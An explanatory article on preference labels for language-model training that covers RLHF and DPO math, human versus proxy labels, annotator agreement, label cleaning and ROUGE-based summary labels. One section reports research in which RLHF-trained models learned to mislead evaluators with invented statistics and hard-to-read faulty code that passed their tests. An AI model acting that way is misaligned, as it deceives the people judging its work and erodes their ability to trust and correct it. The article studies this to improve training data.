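# Human-validated and proxy preference labels in AI alignment data

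## What a preference label is and where it comes from

A preference label is a record that one response to a prompt is better than another. After its first stage of training, a language model has learned only to continue text. Preference labels are a practical way to teach it which continuations people want, so developers collect them by the tens or hundreds of thousands. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although many of the labels now in use don't come from human judges.

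A human-validated label is a preference label that a person gave or confirmed after reading the prompt and both responses and judging the responses by stated criteria. A proxy label comes from a substitute for that judgement, such as forum votes, a formula that counts shared words, or a second language model. Both kinds end up in the same files and are used to train the same models. How far a proxy can replace a person, and how much the person's own choice should be trusted, depend on how the label was produced and how training uses it.

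### From one comparison to a trained model

In an invented example, someone on an advice forum writes that their landlord is raising the rent by 15 percent in March. Their sister has a spare room until August, living there would save money, and their lease requires two months' notice. They ask whether to stay or move out. Two language models each write a summary of the post.

> Summary A: My rent is going up 15 percent in March. I could live with my sister until August and save money, but my lease requires two months' notice. Should I stay or go?
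>
> Summary B: My landlord is raising my rent in March. Should I stay or move in with my sister for good?

An annotator reads a post and two summaries of it, A and B, and picks A. The dataset records the post with A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI gathered 64,832 such comparisons on Reddit posts. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

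To learn from such lines, developers need a rule that connects comparisons with scores. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and the left-hand side is the probability that $y_1$ wins the comparison. The function $r(x,y)$ is a hidden score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If summary A scores one point more than summary B, A wins 73 percent of the time; if it scores two points more, it wins 88 percent of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

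In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues fitted this model to people's choices between video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and compared it to the Elo ratings of chess players. They also assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one option is clearly better. The model is a convenience, and using it does not imply that human values are single numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises treating it as a local approximation to a messier process.

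Nobody can observe $r$ directly. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to estimate it. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\big(1 + e^{\,r_\phi(x,y_l) - r_\phi(x,y_w)}\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of records, $y_w$ the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser), $\phi$ the reward model's adjustable weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the records. The quantity in brackets is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the recorded choice. A record on which the reward model scores the chosen response one point higher adds 0.31 to the sum behind that average. If it scores the chosen response one point lower, the record adds 1.31. Over many records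 the scores come to reproduce whatever regularities lie behind the choices.

The last step trains the language model itself, which the field calls the policy, to produce responses that score well:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step, and the prompts $x$ come from the dataset $D$. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the reference, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In practice, the training program subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$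 from each response's score, so a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy loses about $2.3\beta$. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty makes the policy less likely to collapse onto a single kind of output and keeps it near the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

This training can change a model's behaviour substantially. In the same summarisation work, people preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written reference summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times its size that had only imitated reference summaries.

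Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the best policy for any given score $r$ has a known form, in which the reference probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that relation for the score gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term is intractable to compute, but Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for one prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

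$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each label now trains the policy directly by raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the largest effect where the policy's implied ranking is most wrong. Rafailov and colleagues say that practitioners would like to reuse public preference datasets instead of gathering their own. Practitioners who do so train on choices that other people or automated systems made.

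### A record without a judge

None of these formulas has a symbol for who made the choice. The letters $y_w$ and $y_l$ mean only "chosen" and "rejected", and a file of (prompt, chosen, rejected) triples looks the same whether a careful reader or a short program labeled it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses $Z$ for a person's label and $\widehat{Z}$ for a language model's. Both are attached to a prompt and two responses in the same layout, but different processes produce them, and bias enters wherever those processes assign different probabilities to the same outcome. If whoever compiles the file doesn't record which labels came from the model, the data alone will not show it.

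Proxy labels have been used in place of human ones since the method began. In some of their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used a "synthetic oracle" instead of a person to compare pairs of clips. It immediately chose whichever clip earned more points in the underlying task, and the training algorithm could use these answers without any change.

Current datasets mix sources on a large scale. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a training set that pools about 796,000 pairs from eight public collections. It includes 115,396 pairs from HH-RLHF, labelled by human annotators, and 93,301 from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), based on Reddit users' reactions. Another 340,025 pairs, some 43 percent of the total, come from UltraFeedback and were labelled by OpenAI's model GPT-4. The preferences in different sources can also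 conflict. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found that Reddit users favour informality and jokes, while the annotators of HH-RLHF and of another collection, PRISM, disfavour them. A reward model fitted to the pool is trained on both preferences, with no indication that they come from different people in different settings.

The remedy is to store each label with a record of where it came from. A useful record includes at least who or what judged the responses, what question the judge was asked, what the judge saw, which model or person wrote each response, and whether a person confirmed the label.

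The origin of a preference label matters even when every judge is human. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. One ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they had to keep the pairs from each prompt together. Someone who receives only ungrouped triples can't do this.

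A preference label also depends on how the question is asked. Lambert describes a five-point scale that allows a tie and an eight-point scale that requires a preference for one response, though answers on either scale are usually reduced to "chosen" or "rejected". Judges may also lack context; Ouyang and colleagues note that their annotators could not see the setting in which a customer would use the response. The record should include where the responses came from because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* observes, a dataset whose rejected responses are all obviously bad may teach format and coarse refusals but little about subtle truthfulness.

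Actual datasets fall well short of this. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), they often include timestamps and sometimes annotator identities, but usually omit workload, breaks and the material an annotator saw beforehand. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that tired or distressed annotators judge differently, but this is still a hypothesis and can't be tested on existing data that lacks those fields. The final item, human confirmation, guards against a cruder kind of mislabelling. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical course text, tells readers never to describe automatically collected or model-generated preferences as verified human judgements.

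### The four sources

People are the first source of preference labels. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. This process is slow and expensive, so most comparisons received a label from only one contractor. Contractors can also still rush, misread or disagree.

Extraction means inferring a preference from something people wrote or did for another purpose. SHP contains 385,000 preferences over pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, and each label marks the comment that users collectively favoured. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) converts each preference into the standard triple, with the post as the prompt. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat applications supply a similar signal, though each click applies to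 one response rather than a pair.

Automatic scoring uses a formula or program. In mathematics, the program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Another method, which Lambert describes, is to ask a model for a poem in which each sentence starts with the letter g, ask again without that condition, and label the first poem as chosen. In summarisation, the traditional formula is ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. Stiennon and colleagues call it a rough proxy for quality.

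An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts to compare or grade responses, often with a written rubric. Its labels cost little and can be produced in large numbers. Xia and colleagues report that such judges correlate well with aggregate human opinion on many tasks but have known biases, such as favoring longer answers.

The four sources can give different labels to the two summaries of the rent post. Suppose the invented poster had also written a summary: "Landlord raising my rent 15 percent in March, should I stay or move in with my sister?" Suppose too that someone had posted A and B as comments under the post, B three hours before A.

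| | Annotator | Forum votes | Word overlap | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question put | Which summary better conveys the post to someone who reads nothing else? | None | How many of the words in the poster's summary recur? | Which summary is better? |
| What the judge saw | Post and both summaries | Post and whichever comments were up at the time | Poster's summary, A and B, but not the post | Post and both summaries |
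| Human-validated | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stored record | (post, A, B) | (post, B, A) | (post, B, A) | (post, A, B) |

The annotator picks A because B says "for good" when the post says the room is free only until August, and B also omits the notice period. B wins the vote 41 to 11 because most readers had left before A appeared. Word overlap also favours B, which repeats 15 of the 17 words in the poster's summary, while A repeats 9. The overlap formula doesn't use the post, so it can't detect B's error. The AI judge picks A, but in this example it does so because A is longer, and it would have picked a padded version of B. Its recorded label is identical to the annotator's. The difference would show only on other pairs, where the longer option is not the more accurate one, and by then a reward model may have learned to favour length instead of accuracy.

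Many real labels fall between these categories. In UltraFeedback, an AI judge scores each response, and a program then pairs the top-scoring response with a randomly drawn lower one, so the recorded winner comes from the scores rather than a direct comparison of the pair. A chat application may ask a user which of two answers is better, and that user sees everything an annotator would see but has no stated criteria. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) separates a "gold" set with human annotation from a "silver" set labelled by language models. It trains a reward model on the silver set, tests it on the gold set, and sends the kinds of pairs the model judges badly back for annotation. Few outsiders can see how commercial developers mix human and AI labels, and Lambert writes that the balance behind the latest models is unknown.

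### Choice, endorsement and intention

Even when a label's origin is fully known, it is still unclear whether the label is evidence of the choice the annotator made, the choice the annotator would endorse after seeing the relevant facts and thinking it over, or what the developer intended the model to learn. Training uses the annotator's actual choice because that is what the dataset records.

An annotator can easily choose an answer they would not endorse. One in a hurry might have picked summary B for its smoother sentence, but would have switched after noticing the word "August". Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies his book, traces this distinction to the economists Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that a choice does not by itself reveal a preference, and Albert Hirschman, who added in 1984 that people have preferences about their preferences.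 Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and argue that some recorded choices reflect no preference at all. An annotator who must rate a routine greeting will do so even without a preference, just as survey respondents answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues propose looking for answers that stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings. This filters out noise, but a misinformed person can also answer consistently, so a stable answer is not always one they would endorse.

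The gap between endorsement and intention has a different cause. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each could defend every label on reflection and still have judged a different quality from the one the developer meant. Stiennon and colleagues report this problem in an earlier project, whose models wrote summaries that the annotators rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor. In their own project, they trained annotators until the annotators agreed with the researchers. This brings the annotators' choices closer to the developer's intention, but it doesn't show whether the forum's readers would endorse the result.

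A developer's intention can also differ from the instruction the developer gives. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because the researchers cared most about those. The annotators also had to guess what users wanted, since they had not written most of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues therefore claim only to have aligned their model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves.

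These gaps matter more because labels are used to train models as well as to describe what people like. Training makes the labels a target, and by Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reward model can predict held-out choices accurately and still give high scores to responses unlike any that annotators compared. Training optimizes the policy for high scores, and the KL penalty limits that optimization but doesn't distinguish good responses from those that only score well.

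## How people's judgements are collected and how reliable they are

Developers who pay people for labels use several safeguards before an annotator's first reaction becomes a stored label. These catch carelessness fairly well, but a careful annotator may still have no settled opinion or be unable to tell whether an answer is right.

### From instructions to a stored label

The chip maker Nvidia published the guidelines and filtering rules for its HelpSteer datasets along with the labels, so the collection procedure can be examined in detail. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) gave annotators written criteria for grading each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. During the work, the researchers had to clarify whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation and how to grade helpfulness when the request is unclear. In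 *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to compare two responses directly and give a written reason of 10 to 50 words. Annotators could search the web to check claims but could not use language models, which might have led them to submit a model's judgement as their own.

Annotators also have to qualify. For the first dataset in the series, *HelpSteer* (2023), they took an introductory course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. HelpSteer3-Preference required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. During the work, a project can mix in questions with known answers to find people who click without reading.

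In overlapping assignments, several people label the same item. In HelpSteer2, three annotators graded each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness grades differed by more than two points. Overlap lets a developer measure agreement and outvote one annotator's mistake, but it costs several times as much as a single label.

HelpSteer3-Preference did not let annotators mark a tie. They chose one of six answers, ranging from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, or said that neither response was valid. A tie arises only when the averaged scores round to zero, for instance because one annotator slightly prefers the first response and another slightly prefers the second. Nvidia's team published the tied pairs but left them out of reward-model training. The team dropped a pair if even one annotator said that neither response was valid.

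Adjudication decides which label to keep when people disagree. HelpSteer3-Preference kept the three scores closest to one another, averaged them, and discarded the pair if those three were still more than two points apart. Suppose five annotators compare the two summaries of the rent post on this scale, where −3 means that A is much better and +3 means that B is much better. If they answer −3, −2, −2, −1 and +2, the stored label is −2, which doesn't show that one person preferred B. For HelpSteer2, the labelling company also had at least two people review every annotation, and it removed annotators who regularly disagreed with the others. The published dataset excludes about half of all the annotations.

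### What is public in 2026

According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them, and the largest recent human preference datasets are the HelpSteer ones. HelpSteer3-Preference holds 40,476 comparisons, of which 8,857 concern code and 8,063 are in languages other than English. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Wang and colleagues note in the HelpSteer2 paper that Meta used over a million comparisons for Llama 2 but disclosed little else about them.

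Human preference data is scarce partly because it is expensive. Lambert calls a contract of about $500,000 small, and expects buyers to discard much of the early batches. Many new projects skip human data altogether and use AI labels or ready-made reward models.

Even in a well-run project, ratings can vary with the company that manages the annotators. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators working through Scale AI mostly gave firm verdicts, while those working through Translated gave ratings clustered near the middle of the rating scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that differences in training caused this, although the Translated group's prompts may also have been easier.

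### Agreement, kappa and the ceiling

The simplest measure of reliability is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two judges choose the same response. It flatters the judges, because two people who flip coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each judge kept their own overall proportions but chose at random. Suppose two annotators label 200 pairs, and each picks the first response 100 times. They agree on 146 pairs, or 73 percent. By chance both would pick the first response on a quarter of the pairs and both the second on another quarter, so $p_e = 0.5$ and

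$$\kappa = \frac{0.73 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.46.$$

The two annotators agreed 73 percent of the time, where chance alone would produce 50 percent. This gives a kappa of 0.46, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Kappa also depends on how evenly the answers are split. If both annotators had picked the first response 80 percent of the time, chance agreement would be 68 percent, and the same 73 percent would give a kappa of only 0.16.

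For graded answers, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap, so a weighted kappa of 0.46 does not correspond to 73 percent agreement.

Disagreement between annotators also limits how well any reward model can match their labels. The limit depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs, as well as on how often annotators disagree. For example, suppose each pair is labelled by one annotator, and any two annotators would agree 73 percent of the time. If each annotator independently picks the generally preferred response with the same probability $q$ on every pair, then $q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73$ and $q$ is about 0.84, so a reward model that always found the generally preferred response would match 84 percent of the labels. If annotators are instead unanimous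 on 46 percent of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they still agree 73 percent of the time, but the best possible reward model matches only 73 percent of the labels. A model that scores 72 percent could therefore be one point or twelve points below the best possible score.

Paying for more annotators helps only when their disagreement is random error. In that case, scoring the model against the majority of three annotators raises the highest score it can reach from 84 to about 93 percent. Where opinion is evenly split, that limit stays at 73 percent.

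Published kappas usually describe labels that have already been filtered. In HelpSteer2, the weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after clearer guidelines, extra annotators and the removal of outliers, then to 0.791 after the team dropped about 10 percent of the samples for wide disagreement. The 0.890 reported for HelpSteer3-Preference was also calculated after outliers were removed. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined HelpSteer2's individual annotations, including those left out of the release, and reported a weighted kappa of 0.389 for the preferences implied by the helpfulness scores. For MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, it was 0.268. These lower figures are a better guide to how well two annotators would agree on an unscreened pair.

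### Checking people against reward models

Most older datasets have only one label per pair, so there is no second label to compare it with. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, instead compared the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, with the scores of eight reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public test of reward models. For each label, they counted how many of the eight scored the chosen response higher.

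None of the eight agreed with the annotator on 7.11 percent of the labels, and only one, two or three did on another 18.66 percent. Together, these disputed labels make up about a quarter of the dataset. The share was higher for comparisons about harmlessness (39 percent) than about helpfulness (21 percent).

The researchers then sampled 160 pairs across all levels of agreement and had three new annotators judge each one, which gave 480 annotations. The annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad, and they explained their choices. From these explanations, Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability. The table gives each source's share in three kinds of problem case: pairs where all eight models and most new annotators contradicted the original label, pairs where most new annotators called both responses bad, and pairs where the new annotators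 disagreed among themselves.

| Source of unreliability | Original label contradicted | Both responses bad | New annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

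Some of the mislabelling is hard to defend. When one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the annotator chose a response that suggested asking the dog over one that proposed a bed and toys. If the 64 percent rate also held for every label that all eight models contradicted, such errors would make up less than 5 percent of the dataset. Much of the remaining disagreement is over pairs in which neither response is clearly better, but the original annotators had to pick one.

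The method is partly circular. The committee's models learned from labels given by people and other models, so the audit judges one set of labels using models trained on others. A committee evens out the quirks of single models but not the biases they share. Wang and colleagues list reward models from three of the committee's families, ArmoRM, Starling and Eurus, as trained on data generated by GPT-4. RewardBench itself used GPT-4 to settle some of its correct answers, which, as Wang and colleagues point out in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, favours reward models trained on such data. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their committee may not match true human preferences. Their best defence is that the new annotators agreed with an original label more often when more of the reward models did. That supports using the committee to find suspect labels, but three annotators and 160 pairs are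 limited evidence for overruling people automatically.

### Preferences made up on the spot

All of this assumes that the annotator had a preference to record. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that this holds for many judgements about values. They draw on psychological research in which people choose A over B when asked directly but score B higher when asked to rate both. On this account, people often form a preference only when asked, based on whatever considerations come to mind, and those considerations change with the wording of the question and from day to day.

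Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores that the same person gave to the same or similar material in AI data. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, one annotator rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Another annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. The neutral answer can look balanced or evasive, and Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the shift as a constructed preference.

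In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that ratings differed by 15 points or more in 36 percent of comparisons between similar prompts, but that count includes pairs in which one prompt really was more harmful. Among pairs with equivalent meaning, 29 percent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30. One person gave a 100 to one request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a 0 to another.

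Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of the PluriHarms prompts. In their abstract, Ghafouri and colleagues say this filtering also shifted the mean ratings by over 13 points. In their results, however, 13.19 points is the gap between the more consistent and the less consistent half of the annotators, with the more consistent half rating prompts as more harmful. The scale's upper limit may explain part of that gap, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

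The 18.6 percent figure shows that a majority verdict can depend heavily on who is counted, but not that the filtered majority is closer to what people would endorse. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. Carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the inconsistency, which persisted among people who passed attention checks. Demographic and psychological traits didn't predict who would be inconsistent, so a recruiter could not easily screen out inconsistent people. The finding is limited because both datasets use ratings of single items, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons between clearly better and clearly worse responses probably record stable preferences.

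### Disagreement as a difference of values

Researchers who work on pluralistic alignment, the effort to make models serve people with differing views, object to treating disagreement as a defect. Data from Zhang and colleagues support their objection. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and classified the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair. Length contributed to the disagreement in 38 percent of the sampled MultiPref pairs and 44 percent of the sampled HelpSteer2 pairs. Requests that could be read in two ways contributed in 20 and 22 percent, respectively, and errors in a response in only 14 and 24 percent.

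Yeh and colleagues' audit supports the same conclusion. Subjective questions, differing criteria and differing thresholds accounted for 94 percent of the cases where their new annotators disagreed, while mislabelling accounted for 2 percent.

If these disagreements reflect real differences in preference, the standard practice of keeping only the majority label discards them. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry reward models separated the two responses about as sharply on contested pairs as on pairs where people agreed. Training on every individual annotation did not fix this. A model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response was better at telling the two kinds of pairs apart. Nvidia's filters remove many contested pairs before training, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such disagreements can come from individual preferences as well as mistakes.

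Much of the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues document is about length and layout, and only some of it, such as whether to refuse an unsafe request, is close to a conflict of values. Their data also can't rule out the explanation that Ghafouri and colleagues propose. Two annotators who disagree about length may each hold a firm view, or each may have formed one only when asked. Asking them again would separate these cases. If both repeat their answers, their difference is worth preserving, but if their answers vary, a reward model fitted to their individual tastes would be fitted to noise. Repeating the question still wouldn't show whether they had interpreted it in the same way. Few preference datasets include repeated items, so researchers can't run this test on most published labels.

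### Cleaning the labels afterwards

Many developers inherit a dataset and can only clean it. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. The methods use an AI judge, reward models, or features such as prompt complexity to find suspect pairs, then either remove those pairs or reverse their labels. Yeh and Li applied each method to four datasets, including HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each cleaned dataset with DPO, and compared it with a model trained on the original data.

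Removing suspect pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels. The most dependable method, which removed a pair when more than half of six reward models disagreed with its label, gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. On HH-RLHF, it raised the score from 6.00 to 7.29. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it raised the score from 6.32 to 8.48, while reversing the same labels cut it to 3.18. Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the pairs this method had flagged in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as bare greetings and vague questions. Reversing a label can't repair a comparison that had no good answer, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

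These gains rest mostly on automated scoring. A separate reward model supplied the average reward, and GPT-4o compared the outputs, with ties counted in favour of the cleaned data. People checked GPT-4o's judgements on 50 items from one dataset and mostly agreed with them. Cleaning by reward models may therefore look good partly because another reward model scores the outputs. The advantage also varied with the training method. Under one alternative to DPO, the same cleaning lowered the score on HelpSteer2 from 6.92 to 4.31. Yeh and Li note that nobody has a ground truth for these labels, so the benchmark cannot measure how many bad labels a method misses or how many good ones it discards.

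### When people cannot check the answer

Some tasks have known correct answers, so researchers can check whether the outputs people approve are correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

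For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one version against a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments, and another against a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements of code to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, to imitate how their students checked code.

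After training, people approved more of the outputs, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose in all three setups:

| Training reward | Wrong outputs approved before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple code tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

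The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. They used their full three minutes on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on the code and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch. Some arguments included invented statistics, and some faulty programs were harder to read but passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which points to the training reward as the cause.

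The setting was narrow, with strict time limits and models that are small by current standards, so the percentages don't carry over to today's systems. But on the programming task, the evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another and at only 0.49 with whether the program worked. Agreement statistics would not reveal this weakness, because careful annotators who rely on the same shortcuts will agree on the same mistakes. A filter that keeps the labels people agree on will keep those mistakes too.

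## Word overlap and copying in summarisation

Researchers made some of the first close comparisons between proxy labels and human labels in summarisation. The task suited this work because large collections of articles already came with reference summaries, the field had a standard formula for scoring a new summary against a reference, and annotators could judge a short text directly by reading it. The main experiments date from 2019 and 2020 and used models that are small by current standards, so their percentages are now only of historical interest, but the errors they exposed in both kinds of label still matter.

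### How ROUGE scores a summary

ROUGE, the standard word-overlap formula, is still the most common metric in summarisation. *References Matter* (2025), a study of how summary metrics behave when the reference changes, found it in 79 percent of a sample of recent conference papers in the field.

ROUGE-N counts the n-grams, or runs of $n$ consecutive words, that a candidate summary and a human-written reference have in common. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the candidate contains $c$ n-grams, the reference contains $r$, and $m$ of them match, then recall is $m/r$, precision is $m/c$, and the usual combined score is

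$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{c+r}.$$

For ROUGE-L, $m$ is the length of the shared sequence, and $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the two texts in words. Papers often report the result multiplied by 100.

A false summary can get a higher ROUGE-1 score than a true one. In an invented example, the reference is "The landlord will return my deposit in May", the false summary is "The landlord will keep my deposit in May", and the true summary is "I get my deposit back in May". The false summary has eight words and shares seven of them with the eight-word reference, so its score is $14/16$, or 0.88. The true summary has seven words and shares only "my", "deposit", "in" and "May", so its score is $8/15$, or 0.53.

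| | "The landlord will keep my deposit in May" (false) | "I get my deposit back in May" (true) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.88 | 0.53 |

The formula counts the word that reverses the meaning as one miss in eight and gives no credit for expressing "return" as "get back". A label computed from these scores would record the false summary as the chosen response. A second reference with different wording could raise the true summary's score. But the false summary would still score 0.88 under the common version of ROUGE that takes the best match over all references.

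### Sentence labels that no reader gave

An extractive summariser copies whole sentences from the source, so training one requires a label on every source sentence that marks whether it belongs in the summary. Xu and Lapata (2022), in *Text Summarization with Oracle Expectation*, point out that large datasets contain no such labels from people, only articles and summaries that someone wrote in their own words.

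*SummaRuNNer* (2016), an early neural extractive summariser, used a workaround that became standard. A program starts with an empty summary, adds the source sentence that most raises its ROUGE score against the reference, and repeats this until no remaining sentence raises the score. The program labels the chosen sentences 1 and the rest 0, and the summariser trains on these labels as ground truth. The labels are scored automatically and apply to sentences instead of pairs of responses, but training on them still assumes that the chosen set of sentences makes a better summary than any other set.

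The greedy search is itself an approximation. An article of 30 sentences has 4,060 possible three-sentence summaries, and longer articles have many more. *Enumeration of Extractive Oracle Summaries* (2017) classifies the exact search as NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

Xu and Lapata illustrate the result with a news article about a missing 12-year-old girl. According to the reference summary, she disappeared at around 2 am, police believed an older man might have driven her towards London, and she has been found safe and well in Croydon. Among the article's first ten sentences, the greedy search marked the second, fourth and fifth as correct. Beam search, which considers many partial summaries at once, marked the first and fifth. The second sentence reports both the disappearance at 2 am and the safe return, but only the greedy search marked it as correct.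 The tenth sentence repeats the reference almost word for word, with the girl "found safe and well in Croydon". Neither procedure marked it as correct, presumably because the sentences they had already chosen covered most of those words.

A sentence labelled 0 may therefore still be important to a reader, and one labelled 1 may not read well in the finished summary. The article's fourth sentence, for example, begins with "The child", which makes sense only after an earlier sentence has introduced her. The label also depends on one person's summary, and another person might have summarised the article differently but just as well. In news articles, greedy labelling tends to select the opening sentences, and Xu and Lapata note that systems trained on these labels do not transfer easily to other kinds of text.

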